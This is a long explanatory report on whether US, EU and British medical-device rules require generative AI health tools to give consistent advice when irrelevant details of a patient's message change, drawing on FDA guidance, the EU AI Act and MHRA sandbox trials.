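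For Unpacked, such a test could repeat the same conversation in different voices and accents. For HypertensionOS, it could check that the system ignores misspelled words but takes account of a mention of pregnancy, because Cadence excludes pregnant patients.

The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* reports that taking part in the pilot doesn't indicate whether the FDA will later authorize a device, and that nobody has specified what will happen to the device or its users if the data are inconclusive.

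### How much a premarket test would miss

No AI in clinical use in the US currently has to pass a consistency test, since the FDA doesn't require one even for devices. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how it should evaluate generative AI devices before and after sale. If it required a consistency test in premarket review, the test would cover image analysis, urgent alerts and the patient software that the agency actively regulates. It would not cover exempt decision support, most note-writing tools, products under enforcement discretion and probably general chatbots. It would cover TEMPO devices only when their makers applied for authorization.

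Device law probably leaves out most medical use of language models, though nobody appears to have measured the share of clinical use it leaves out. In the American Medical Association's survey, more physicians used AI to write notes and care plans than to help with diagnosis, and some of the diagnostic tools are probably exempt too. Many of the chatbots patients consult on their own are general products. Surveys of use can't give an exact share because they count people rather than medical decisions.

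Tools that sort patients' messages are difficult to classify under device law because one tool could both send billing questions to the billing office, which is administrative, and decide how soon a nurse will read about a swollen calf, which is closer to triage. The FDA counts a program as a device if it advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist center.

Hospitals also build some of these tools themselves, as Duke's health system has done. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than regulating it as a commercial device or leaving it unregulated.

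A test that applied only to reviewed devices would also give companies a reason to avoid review. A company could have its software list three treatments instead of one, or sell it to clinicians instead of patients, without making the underlying model any more consistent. The same foundation model might then be used in both a symptom checker that had passed the test and a general chatbot that had never been tested. A patient asking about a swollen calf could not easily tell whether the tool he was using had passed.

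## What proof of consistency does the FDA ask for?

The FDA has no standard consistency test for medical AI and no required score. A company must show that its device meets the standard for its route to market, but it largely chooses which tests to use as evidence. In a nonbinding discussion paper in August 2026, the agency suggested that makers of generative AI devices might check whether a device's output changes when an input is paraphrased or run again.

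### Three routes to market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (low) to Class III (high). Many Class I devices need no review before sale. Most other devices take one of three routes:

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those similar to a device already lawfully on sale | The new device has the same intended use as the older one and is as safe and effective |
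| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any special ones for this kind of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Scientific evidence about this particular device gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

None of these standards mentions consistency, though FDA reviewers can ask a company for more evidence if they think a product's safety depends on consistency.

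A 510(k) compares a new product with an older one, called the predicate, so the evidence required depends partly on what the older product did. If patients typed numbers into the predicate, its maker had no reason to test whether a frightened tone changed the output. The maker of a new version that patients talk to may not have to test this either, unless a reviewer raises it.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls, which are requirements that later devices of the same kind must also meet. It could use a special control to require every later symptom checker to pass a consistency test.

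Companies seldom run large clinical trials for AI devices. Only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized were linked to registered prospective trials, according to *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026). Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The other devices may have been tested in other ways.

### What the 2025 draft guidance recommends

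In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit for devices that use AI. It calls for objective evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. This evidence can include studies of repeatability and reproducibility, and results for subgroups of patients.

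Repeatability means getting the same result when a test is rerun under the same conditions, and reproducibility means getting the same result when conditions such as the operator or site change. A repeatability study of a language model would measure how much its answers vary when it is given the same message again, so it wouldn't detect flips. Subgroup results wouldn't detect them either, because they compare different patients rather than two versions of one patient's message.

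The published text is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". Even a final version would contain only recommendations, so it couldn't require a company to run a consistency test.

The FDA's outside advisers on digital health had gone slightly further in November 2024. According to the FDA's summary of their meeting, they recommended that the evidence for a generative AI device include its error rates and stress test results. These tests could include messages with typing errors or an anxious tone. The advisers noted that a company might struggle to supply this evidence if its device used someone else's foundation model.

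### What the FDA accepted from UpDoc

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, insulin doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or talking, and the app works out the next dose from the clinician's rules.

The FDA cleared UpDoc through a 510(k) on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company described UpDoc in June 2026 as the first cleared medical software in which patients interact with a large language model. The FDA's public documents on the clearance refer only to a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model. After the August discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive still reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated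 way.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator. Patients enter their readings into d-Nav by keypad or from a glucose meter. The FDA classifies both devices under its regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value" calculators, which was written for lung tests.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* has "Not applicable" under non-clinical performance and clinical studies. The FDA relied instead on software documentation and on usability studies, in which patients and clinicians tried the app's critical tasks. The patients varied in how well they managed their diabetes and how familiar they were with technology. In its own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, UpDoc also lists cybersecurity testing and confirms that it did no clinical testing.

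This evidence is not as weak as it sounds, because the app's design removes much of the risk of inconsistent advice. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* concludes from the public record that the conversation is only the interface and that a fixed protocol calculates the dose. Once the app has recorded a reading of 180, the dose should be the same whether the patient was calm or frantic.

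The app can still make mistakes when it turns speech into data. If a patient says "one-eighteen" and the app records 180, the patient may get too much insulin, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar. UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover. This safeguard fails if the app misses a symptom that a patient mentions in passing. A consistency test could present the same readings and symptoms in different accents, moods and phrasings, then compare what the app recorded. UpDoc may have done something similar in its software testing, but the public record includes no such results.

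The clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes changes a company may later make without a new application. UpDoc may add languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, and new ways of entering data. Each change must pass every automated test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same dose. Data entered by a new method must exactly match manually entered values.

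This last condition is the closest thing in the record to a pass mark for consistency, and it allows no mismatches. A standard this strict is workable for a blood sugar reading because there is a single correct value, but it would be much harder to apply to free-text advice about a swollen calf.

### Where the 2026 discussion paper came from

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. It starts from the premise that nobody can test a generative AI device on everything a user might type. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing.

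No exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so medical boards test a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise new doctors and check them again later. Several researchers have proposed treating clinical AI the same way. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cites a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* and a 2026 licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*. The agency describes two recent proposals as based on the view that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. Eglovitch reports that they would replace those rules with training requirements, licensing exams, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA is considering a looser version adapted to device law.

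The comparison with doctors is weakest on consistency. A medical board doesn't have to check whether a candidate who answers a question correctly would get it wrong in lower-case letters, but language models do need this check, because lower-case letters alone reduced accuracy in *The Medium is the Message*. A doctor's license also covers one person, whereas a flaw in a widely used model affects patients at every hospital that uses it. An exam for AI therefore needs to test whether answers stay the same when irrelevant details change, which human exams can leave out.

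### The risk grid

The FDA's first step would be to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis shows how independently the function acts:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action on its own.

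The other axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics places suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low on the grid, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department high. Among devices that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

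A chatbot that tells a man with a swollen calf to stay home would be giving him directive advice, and a mistake could have severe consequences. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice any less directive, so the company couldn't rely on that disclaimer to lower the risk. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an answer.

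A conversation can start with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so testing only the first reply could understate the risk. The FDA counts both under-triage and over-triage as potential harms, so sending everybody to the hospital wouldn't make a device safe.

A device's position in the grid would determine how much evidence it needs, but the FDA doesn't specify the amount for each position. The agency also doesn't explain how the grid relates to the three device classes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

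### Testing the finished product

The second step would be benchmarking, or running the device through standard tests outside patient care. The FDA would test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the foundation model. This matters for consistency because a company's hidden instructions can change how stable a model's answers are, as Panda and colleagues found with their four prompts.

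Innolitics lists ten elements that a maker might test, depending on the device's use and risk:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety | S.1 recognizing emergencies; S.2 staying within its intended role; S.3 admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | E.1 medical knowledge; E.2 gathering information; E.3 calculations such as doses; E.4 communication |
| Generalizability | R.1 robustness, reliability and reproducibility; R.2 performance in subgroups |
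| Agentic devices only | A.1 planning and carrying out tasks with several steps |

R.1 is the closest to a consistency test. It would examine repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the input and long conversations. Applied to the patient with the swollen calf, these might look as follows:

| What R.1 would vary | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Send the original message ten times |
| Paraphrases | "Since Tuesday I've had a puffed-up, aching left calf. I'd taken a ten-hour flight two days before that" |
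| Input order | Mention the flight first and the swelling last |
| Long conversations | Mention the calf after twenty messages about sleep and diet |

If the advice changed from "come in today" to "rest at home" in any of these cases, the device would have a problem that an ordinary accuracy test could miss. But Innolitics' account of R.1 doesn't mention typing errors, an anxious tone or stray facts. A maker could include them as kinds of paraphrase, or it could use only tidy paraphrases written by a language model. A good result on tidy paraphrases would show little about how the device handles a frightened patient's message.

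Other elements cover some of these gaps. S.2 includes emotional manipulation by users who push a device beyond its intended role, but not patients who are simply upset. R.2 includes people with different levels of literacy, and those with lower literacy may make more spelling mistakes. None of the ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, is a separate test of the effect of irrelevant personal facts, such as a patient's income or the date on a lease.

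The FDA's list better covers details that should change the advice. E.1 includes drug interactions and special populations, and E.3 includes doses that depend on weight or kidney function. A device that ignored every personal detail would do badly on these.

### Why subgroup results are not enough

R.2 would compare a device's performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels. The comparison could show that a device works poorly for people with a certain accent, which no test on neatly typed cases would detect. But equal performance across groups doesn't prove that group labels have no effect.

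Suppose a device is right for 90 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men. It misses heart attacks in the other ten women and depression in the other ten men, but would have caught each one if the patient's gender had been different. Accuracy is the same for both groups, yet 20 of the 200 patients got the wrong advice because of their gender. Rerunning each case with the gender swapped would reveal all 20 errors.

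Rewriting the same cases also takes fewer of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% accuracy in one group and 85% in another, a tester would need about 685 patients in each group, or 1,370 in all. If the tester instead runs every case in two versions, the number of cases is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $D$ is the share of cases in which the answer changes between right and wrong, and $d$ is the overall fall in accuracy. If 7% of cases go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, then $D$ is 0.09, $d$ is 0.05 and about 280 cases are enough.

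However, this works only for details that testers can change without changing the rest of the case. Speakers of a dialect may describe pain in ways that a rewrite wouldn't capture, so makers also need to test with real speakers.

### Who would set and mark the test

According to Hall Render, the FDA expects a company to choose its test methods, scoring rules and acceptance criteria before testing. This prevents the company from choosing a pass mark after seeing its score. But the FDA gives no numerical pass mark for R.1 or anything else. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA also doesn't discuss how a company should work out the design requirements that acceptance criteria depend on.

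The paper also doesn't bar the sale of devices that fail consistency tests. If a company reported that typing errors changed its device's advice in 6% of cases, it could argue that most of the changes were harmless. FDA reviewers might disagree, but they would have no published limit to cite.

The experts who mark the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Innolitics reports that the FDA would apply the same principle if a language model marked the answers. A consistency test also needs to check how consistent such a marker is, which testers can do by having it mark the same replies twice. If it classifies a reply as "come in" one time and "stay home" the next, the test will wrongly count a flip by the device.

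A foundation model may have seen public test questions in training. It might then answer the original question from memory but get the rewritten version wrong, and that mistake would look like a reaction to an irrelevant detail. The FDA asks whether outside organizations could keep sets of test cases secret, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Standard tests can't fully predict what will happen in a clinic, so the third step would be to try the device under real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways of doing this, in roughly increasing order of rigor and patient exposure. None of them automatically reveals inconsistent advice, but some could easily do so:

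| Method | How it works | Could it reveal inconsistency? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored information from real patients | Yes, if testers also give it rewritten versions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside normal care, but its output doesn't affect patients | Yes, if it processes each message in two wordings |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors play patients | Yes, if they play the same case calmly and frantically |
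| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Seldom, because they judge one case at a time |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients whose care involves the device | Seldom, because each patient describes the problem only once |

Actors would be especially useful for devices that patients talk to, because a voice reveals fear and accent that typed text doesn't. They also avoid some weaknesses of messages written by a language model. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

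Whether a device passes also depends on what it is compared with. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". If the median clinician were the standard for consistency, a device could pass while changing its advice as often as a typical doctor does, a rate that nobody has measured well.

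Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA might sometimes evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team. Flips that clinicians catch would then not count against the maker. But clinicians who see one case at a time can't spot inconsistency, so the device should also be tested for consistency separately.

### Less proof before sale, more checks after

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty regarding a GenAI-enabled device's benefit-risk profile" if the maker monitors the device more closely after sale. The monitoring could take three forms:

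- repeating the benchmark tests on a schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model;
- having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs;
- watching for performance to worsen as patients, data or the model change.

Innolitics supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a device on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to advise device makers and has promoted the idea since 2024, but its point about testing only one version is a good one. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because the agency has allowed for similar trades before but been reluctant to make them.

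It makes sense to wait until after sale for evidence that only real use can provide, such as whether patients recover sooner. There is no good reason to wait for evidence of consistency, because it can be collected without putting any patient at risk. A test with 500 cases in five versions, each run five times, produces 12,500 replies. Clinicians have to check the cases and rewrites first, but a computer can do the rest.

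Monitoring is also a poor way to discover flips, because each real patient sends only one version of a message. Repeating the original consistency test after the product goes on sale would avoid this problem.

### Testing again after a model update

A consistency result applies only to the version the company tested. Under current rules, a company with a 510(k) needs a new one for a major change to the device's intended use or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It doesn't need one for changes that an authorized PCCP covers. Either way, the company must review, approve and document design changes, according to the FDA's letter to UpDoc. UpDoc's plan has no category for replacing its language model, so the company would have to judge whether such a change required a new application.

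These rules work best when the device maker decides on the change. But a foundation model's developer may update the model on its own servers without involving the device maker. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Innolitics had earlier proposed running a fixed test every night. It also advises device makers to negotiate the right to stay on one version of a model and to be notified of changes.

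The FDA suggests that after an update, a company could repeat the premarket tests and compare the results with the original ones. To check consistency, the tester should compare the two versions case by case and look for new harmful flips, because comparing only the flip rates could miss changes in the advice. For example, if typing errors changed the advice for 5% of cases both before and after an update, the affected cases could all be different, and some patients might now get worse advice on their original messages.

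The next step after the test is unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's options, which range from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. A PCCP might allow some updates, but companies can't easily describe in advance how a future model will differ. The plan could instead specify the test that any new model must pass. UpDoc's plan already does something similar for smaller changes.

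The FDA also proposes a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model could confidentially give the agency information such as known failures, results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications if the developer allowed it. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

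### What happens next

The FDA says on its page about the discussion paper that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and by November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper is meant to inform future guidance.

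Covington expects that formal policy could take several months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on an earlier generation of AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. The agency tried out new ideas before then, authorizing the first PCCPs as early as 2020. A consistency requirement could likewise first appear in the FDA's decision on a single product.

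## What do European and British rules require?

Neither EU nor British law requires companies to rewrite a patient's message and check whether their software still gives the same advice. EU law comes closer, because it already requires makers to design medical software to be repeatable and reliable, and from August 2028 the AI Act will require them to test most AI medical devices against thresholds set in advance. In Great Britain, many makers can sell such software without outside assessment.

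### How the EU classifies medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. As in the US, a general chatbot can fall outside the rules if its maker doesn't intend it for medicine. But the MDR has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can check.

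Devices fall into four classes, from Class I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to Class III. Rule 11 of the MDR sorts software mainly by the harm that could follow from a decision based on it:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs decisions that could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible decline | III |
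| Monitors the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs if a change could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Under a literal reading of Rule 11, software that advises the man with the swollen calf belongs in Class III, because a missed clot can kill him. EU guidance makes the rule less strict by also taking into account how directly the software determines a patient's care. Advice on whether to see a doctor determines care less directly than a diagnosis does, so the software is more likely to be in Class IIb.

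Companies can certify most Class I devices themselves. For higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company approved by a national authority to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical files, which include the clinical evidence, risk analysis and software test results. It examines the file of every Class III device but only a sample of Class IIa files. It can ask for more tests, but it mostly judges the evidence that the company supplies, so it may miss a weakness that the company never looked for.

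Annex I of the MDR, which applies to devices of every class, requires makers to design software "to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". Repeatability concerns only variation from one run to the next, but reliability is broader. If a maker invites patients to describe symptoms in their own words, a device that gives worse advice when patients misspell those words is arguably unreliable for its intended use.

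A more specific requirement in Annex I is that a device for lay people must perform properly despite "variation that can be reasonably anticipated in the lay person's technique and environment". This wording best fits a patient who puts on a blood pressure cuff badly, but typing is also a technique, and any company can anticipate that frightened people will make mistakes. A notified body could cite this requirement when asking for a consistency test of a symptom checker, but not of software that only clinicians use.

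### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it, which covers most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment. The act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Notified bodies will check medical devices against the AI Act's requirements as part of their usual assessment.

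Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The second requirement mostly means that performance should not get worse over time, rather than that a system must give consistent advice. A system's overall accuracy can stay steady even if irrelevant patient information changes some of its answers.

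The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise when people use them. A patient's typing errors fit this description well, but a frightened tone does not, because fear isn't an error. The requirement also sets no limit on how often a system's advice may change.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a consistency test. Before sale, companies must test that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But each company chooses its own metrics and thresholds, so it could measure accuracy on tidy text and never measure how often irrelevant information changes the advice.

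Article 10 requires companies to train and test their systems on data that is "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". Companies must also look for biases in the data that could affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. It is less clear how far these duties apply to the training data of a foundation model that another company built.

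Representative data don't guarantee consistent advice, because comparing groups of patients doesn't show whether the advice for one patient would change if an irrelevant detail changed. The comparison also requires information about real patients, and EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive details such as ethnicity. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recent amendments to the AI Act widen the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. A test that changes the ethnicity of an invented patient avoids the privacy restriction because it uses nobody's personal data.

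The four ways of rewriting the calf-pain message therefore fall under different rules, and none of the rules limits how often the advice may change:

| Rewrite | Closest EU rule | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | AI Act, Article 15 | Well |
| Anxious tone | MDR, Annex I, on lay users | Arguably, but only for devices that patients use |
| Different gender | AI Act, Article 10 | Partly, because it governs the data and not the advice |
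| A fact about the patient's lease | MDR, Annex I, on reliability | Only in general terms |

The AI Act should at least make test results easier to obtain. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how robust the system was in testing and what could reduce that robustness. A hospital could ask whether the tests included patients' typing errors.

### When the AI Act's duties start

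None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Act set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices, but the EU has postponed it through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The duties now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, according to the law firm COBALT. For the uses listed in Annex III, they begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An emergency triage tool could fall into both groups, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Devices already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

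The EU postponed the duties largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to meet them weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says these standards should make it easier to turn the legal requirements into practical procedures.

The EU could still exempt medical devices from some of the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, but the Omnibus didn't make that change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reported in the spring, after negotiators reached a provisional deal, that these devices would remain high-risk and that the question would move to the planned revision of the MDR. The Omnibus also has a mechanism for relieving particular sectors of some duties, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus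 AI* (2026). If the EU eventually adopts the Commission's proposal, the MDR's brief wording on repeatability and reliability could matter more than the AI Act's testing requirements.

### How Britain regulates medical software

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses rules from 2002 that implement older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the newer EU regulations. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) acknowledges that the British framework was written mainly for static, predictable devices.

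Britain has the same four classes as the EU, and private assessors called approved bodies examine most devices above Class I. But Britain's older rules contain no Rule 11. Software that informs a medical decision can remain in Class I unless it does something more, such as allowing a "direct diagnosis". If it stays in Class I, its maker registers it with the MHRA and declares that it complies. Experts advising the MHRA noted that when a Class I device enters the market, nobody verifies the purpose its maker has stated.

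It is unclear what counts as "direct diagnosis" by a language model. Telling a user that they appear to have iron deficiency anemia is more clearly diagnostic than pointing out a low hemoglobin result, but either could lead the user to act. If a symptom checker tells the man with the swollen calf to see a doctor today without mentioning a clot, its maker might argue that the software belongs in Class I.

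The MHRA has said that language-model tools are not medical devices, and so fall outside the rules, if they are intended only to transcribe or summarize consultations, draft letters or suggest billing and record codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

### What the AI Airlock trials found

Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and regulators try out ways of testing medical AI. The companies collect and analyze the results themselves, so the trials are better evidence about test methods than about the safety of particular products.

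The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a pilot trial of SmartGuideline, an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions using British medical guidelines. AutoMedica asked it 1,000 questions ten times each and used automatic measures to assess how similar the answers were. The wording varied, but the answers scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning.

These scores are a poor substitute for counting flips. "Start 5 mg once a day" and "Start 50 mg once a day" share nearly all their words and would probably score as very similar, though the second could be an overdose. An average over 10,000 answers also can't show how many contained such an error. AutoMedica repeated identical questions, so the test measured variation between runs and not the effect of wording.

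The trial did find an effect of wording in another way. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no answer when a user asked for the "referral criteria". This kind of failure was more common in an early version, which had strict rules to prevent invented answers:

| | Major invented or false statements | Failed to answer |
|---|---|---|
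| Early SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o, same stage | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |

A later version of SmartGuideline failed to answer less often, in 5 of 436 cases (1.1%), and again invented no statements. GPT-4o made 23 false or unsupported statements in 436 answers. A company may therefore make a system safer in one respect while making it more sensitive to wording, at least for a time.

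AutoMedica rated each system's risk by multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score. SmartGuideline's failures to answer got 2 × 1 = 2, while GPT-4o's false statements got 3 × 3 = 9. The severity score of 1 rests on the argument that a missing answer gives a clinician nothing to act on. That score is too low if the clinician takes a missing answer to mean that no guideline recommends a referral.

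The pilot also showed that such tests are hard to mark. Philips, which was developing a tool to write the conclusions of radiology reports, asked two radiologists to rate on a five-point scale how similar 20 real reports were to artificial versions. Their ratings showed no significant agreement, and one of the radiologists found the scale difficult. It is probably easier to ask whether the right decision changes, as earlier consistency studies did, than to ask how alike two texts are.

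A language model did only moderately well as a marker. When Philips used one to score 70 conclusions, the radiologists accepted 84% of its scores for clarity but only 65% of those for completeness. The model also gave higher marks to conclusions that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones. In a consistency test, a model like this could give two answers different scores for quality when only their style differed.

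The second phase of the Airlock showed that a safeguard can pass an artificial test but make little difference in practice. TORTUS, which turns consultations into clinical notes, had a filter to stop users from manipulating the model into acting outside its intended purpose. The filter worked well in simulated attacks but had no significant effect in clinics, where users weren't attacking it. With all of TORTUS's safeguards off, about 39% of real notes showed signs of possible out-of-scope content, compared with 20% when they were on. Testers should therefore base the typing errors and anxious phrases in their tests on real patients' messages, or they may measure sensitivity to things patients seldom write.

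The plan for an NHS tool that summarizes hospital stays shows one way to test medical AI after updates. It blocks a change, such as a new foundation model, if the tool then fails preset checks on invented content and completeness. The NHS could add a limit on harmful flips to this plan. The MHRA recommends that companies justify such limits on clinical as well as statistical grounds, because a statistically significant change may not matter to patients. But the agency gives no figure, and the pilot's planned workshop exercise on run-to-run variation did not take place because time ran out.

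### What the National Commission recommended

In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to propose a new framework. The commission published its report on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting the recommendations doesn't change the law, and the government still has to put them into effect.

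HTN reports that the commission was concerned about software that makers place in Class I themselves, because regulators know little about its risks and benefits. It recommended a new classification system to address this, and suggested that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. These changes would probably improve consistency more than any change to the tests, because no outside assessor currently has to see a Class I product's results.

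The commission also proposed staged authorization. A company could first introduce a product, under extra controls, at hospitals or clinics that have shown they can manage AI safely, while gathering evidence for full approval. Other recommendations include fines for makers that break the law and more regular reporting on how AI devices perform. HTN's summary doesn't mention a consistency test, but the MHRA could make one a condition of entering the first stage.

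The next phase of the Airlock will focus on monitoring devices after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### Is there a standard robustness test?

International standards define robustness, but no established standard includes a ready-made test for consistency in medical advice. ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology, describes robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Like Article 15, this definition concerns overall performance, which can stay the same even when individual answers flip.

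The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness tests for neural networks, the technology behind language models. Its second part, from 2023, deals with mathematical proofs that a network's output stays stable when the input changes slightly. A typical property to prove is

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f(x)$ is the system's decision on the original input, $x'$ is an altered input, $d$ measures how far apart the two inputs are, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. For an X-ray, $d$ could be the change in each pixel's brightness.

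This approach transfers poorly to patients' messages because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its medical importance. Changing "The right leg is fine" to "The right leg isn't fine" changes the medical facts by adding three characters. The anxious version of the calf-pain message adds nearly a hundred characters without changing them. Clinicians would have to specify which rewrites are allowed, because no value of $\varepsilon$ can determine this.

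Medical device standards are no more specific. ISO 14971, on risk management, requires manufacturers to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The MHRA reviewed this and related standards and concluded that companies need more guidance on testing systems whose answers vary. In the Philips trial, it found no specific standards or acceptance criteria for language models.

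The planned European standards could fill this gap. Once the EU recognizes a harmonized standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An official consistency test is therefore most likely to appear in a European standard on accuracy and robustness. Companies could still use another method, but they would have to justify it to their notified body.

### Who must show consistency, and to whom?

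| | Who has to provide evidence | Who checks it | What measure applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Makers of devices that need FDA review | The FDA | No fixed measure |
| EU | Makers of all medical device software | A notified body, for Class IIa and above | Repeatability and reliability, with no set score. From August 2028, also thresholds that the maker sets in advance |
| Great Britain | Makers of all medical device software | An approved body, for Class IIa and above | No fixed measure |

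In practice, the rules differ mainly in how much software an outsider examines. For example, a tool that lists possible antibiotics for a doctor to choose from can be exempt from device law in the US. In the EU, it would be at least Class IIa, so a notified body would have to certify its maker. In Great Britain, the maker might be able to place the tool in Class I and certify it without outside review.

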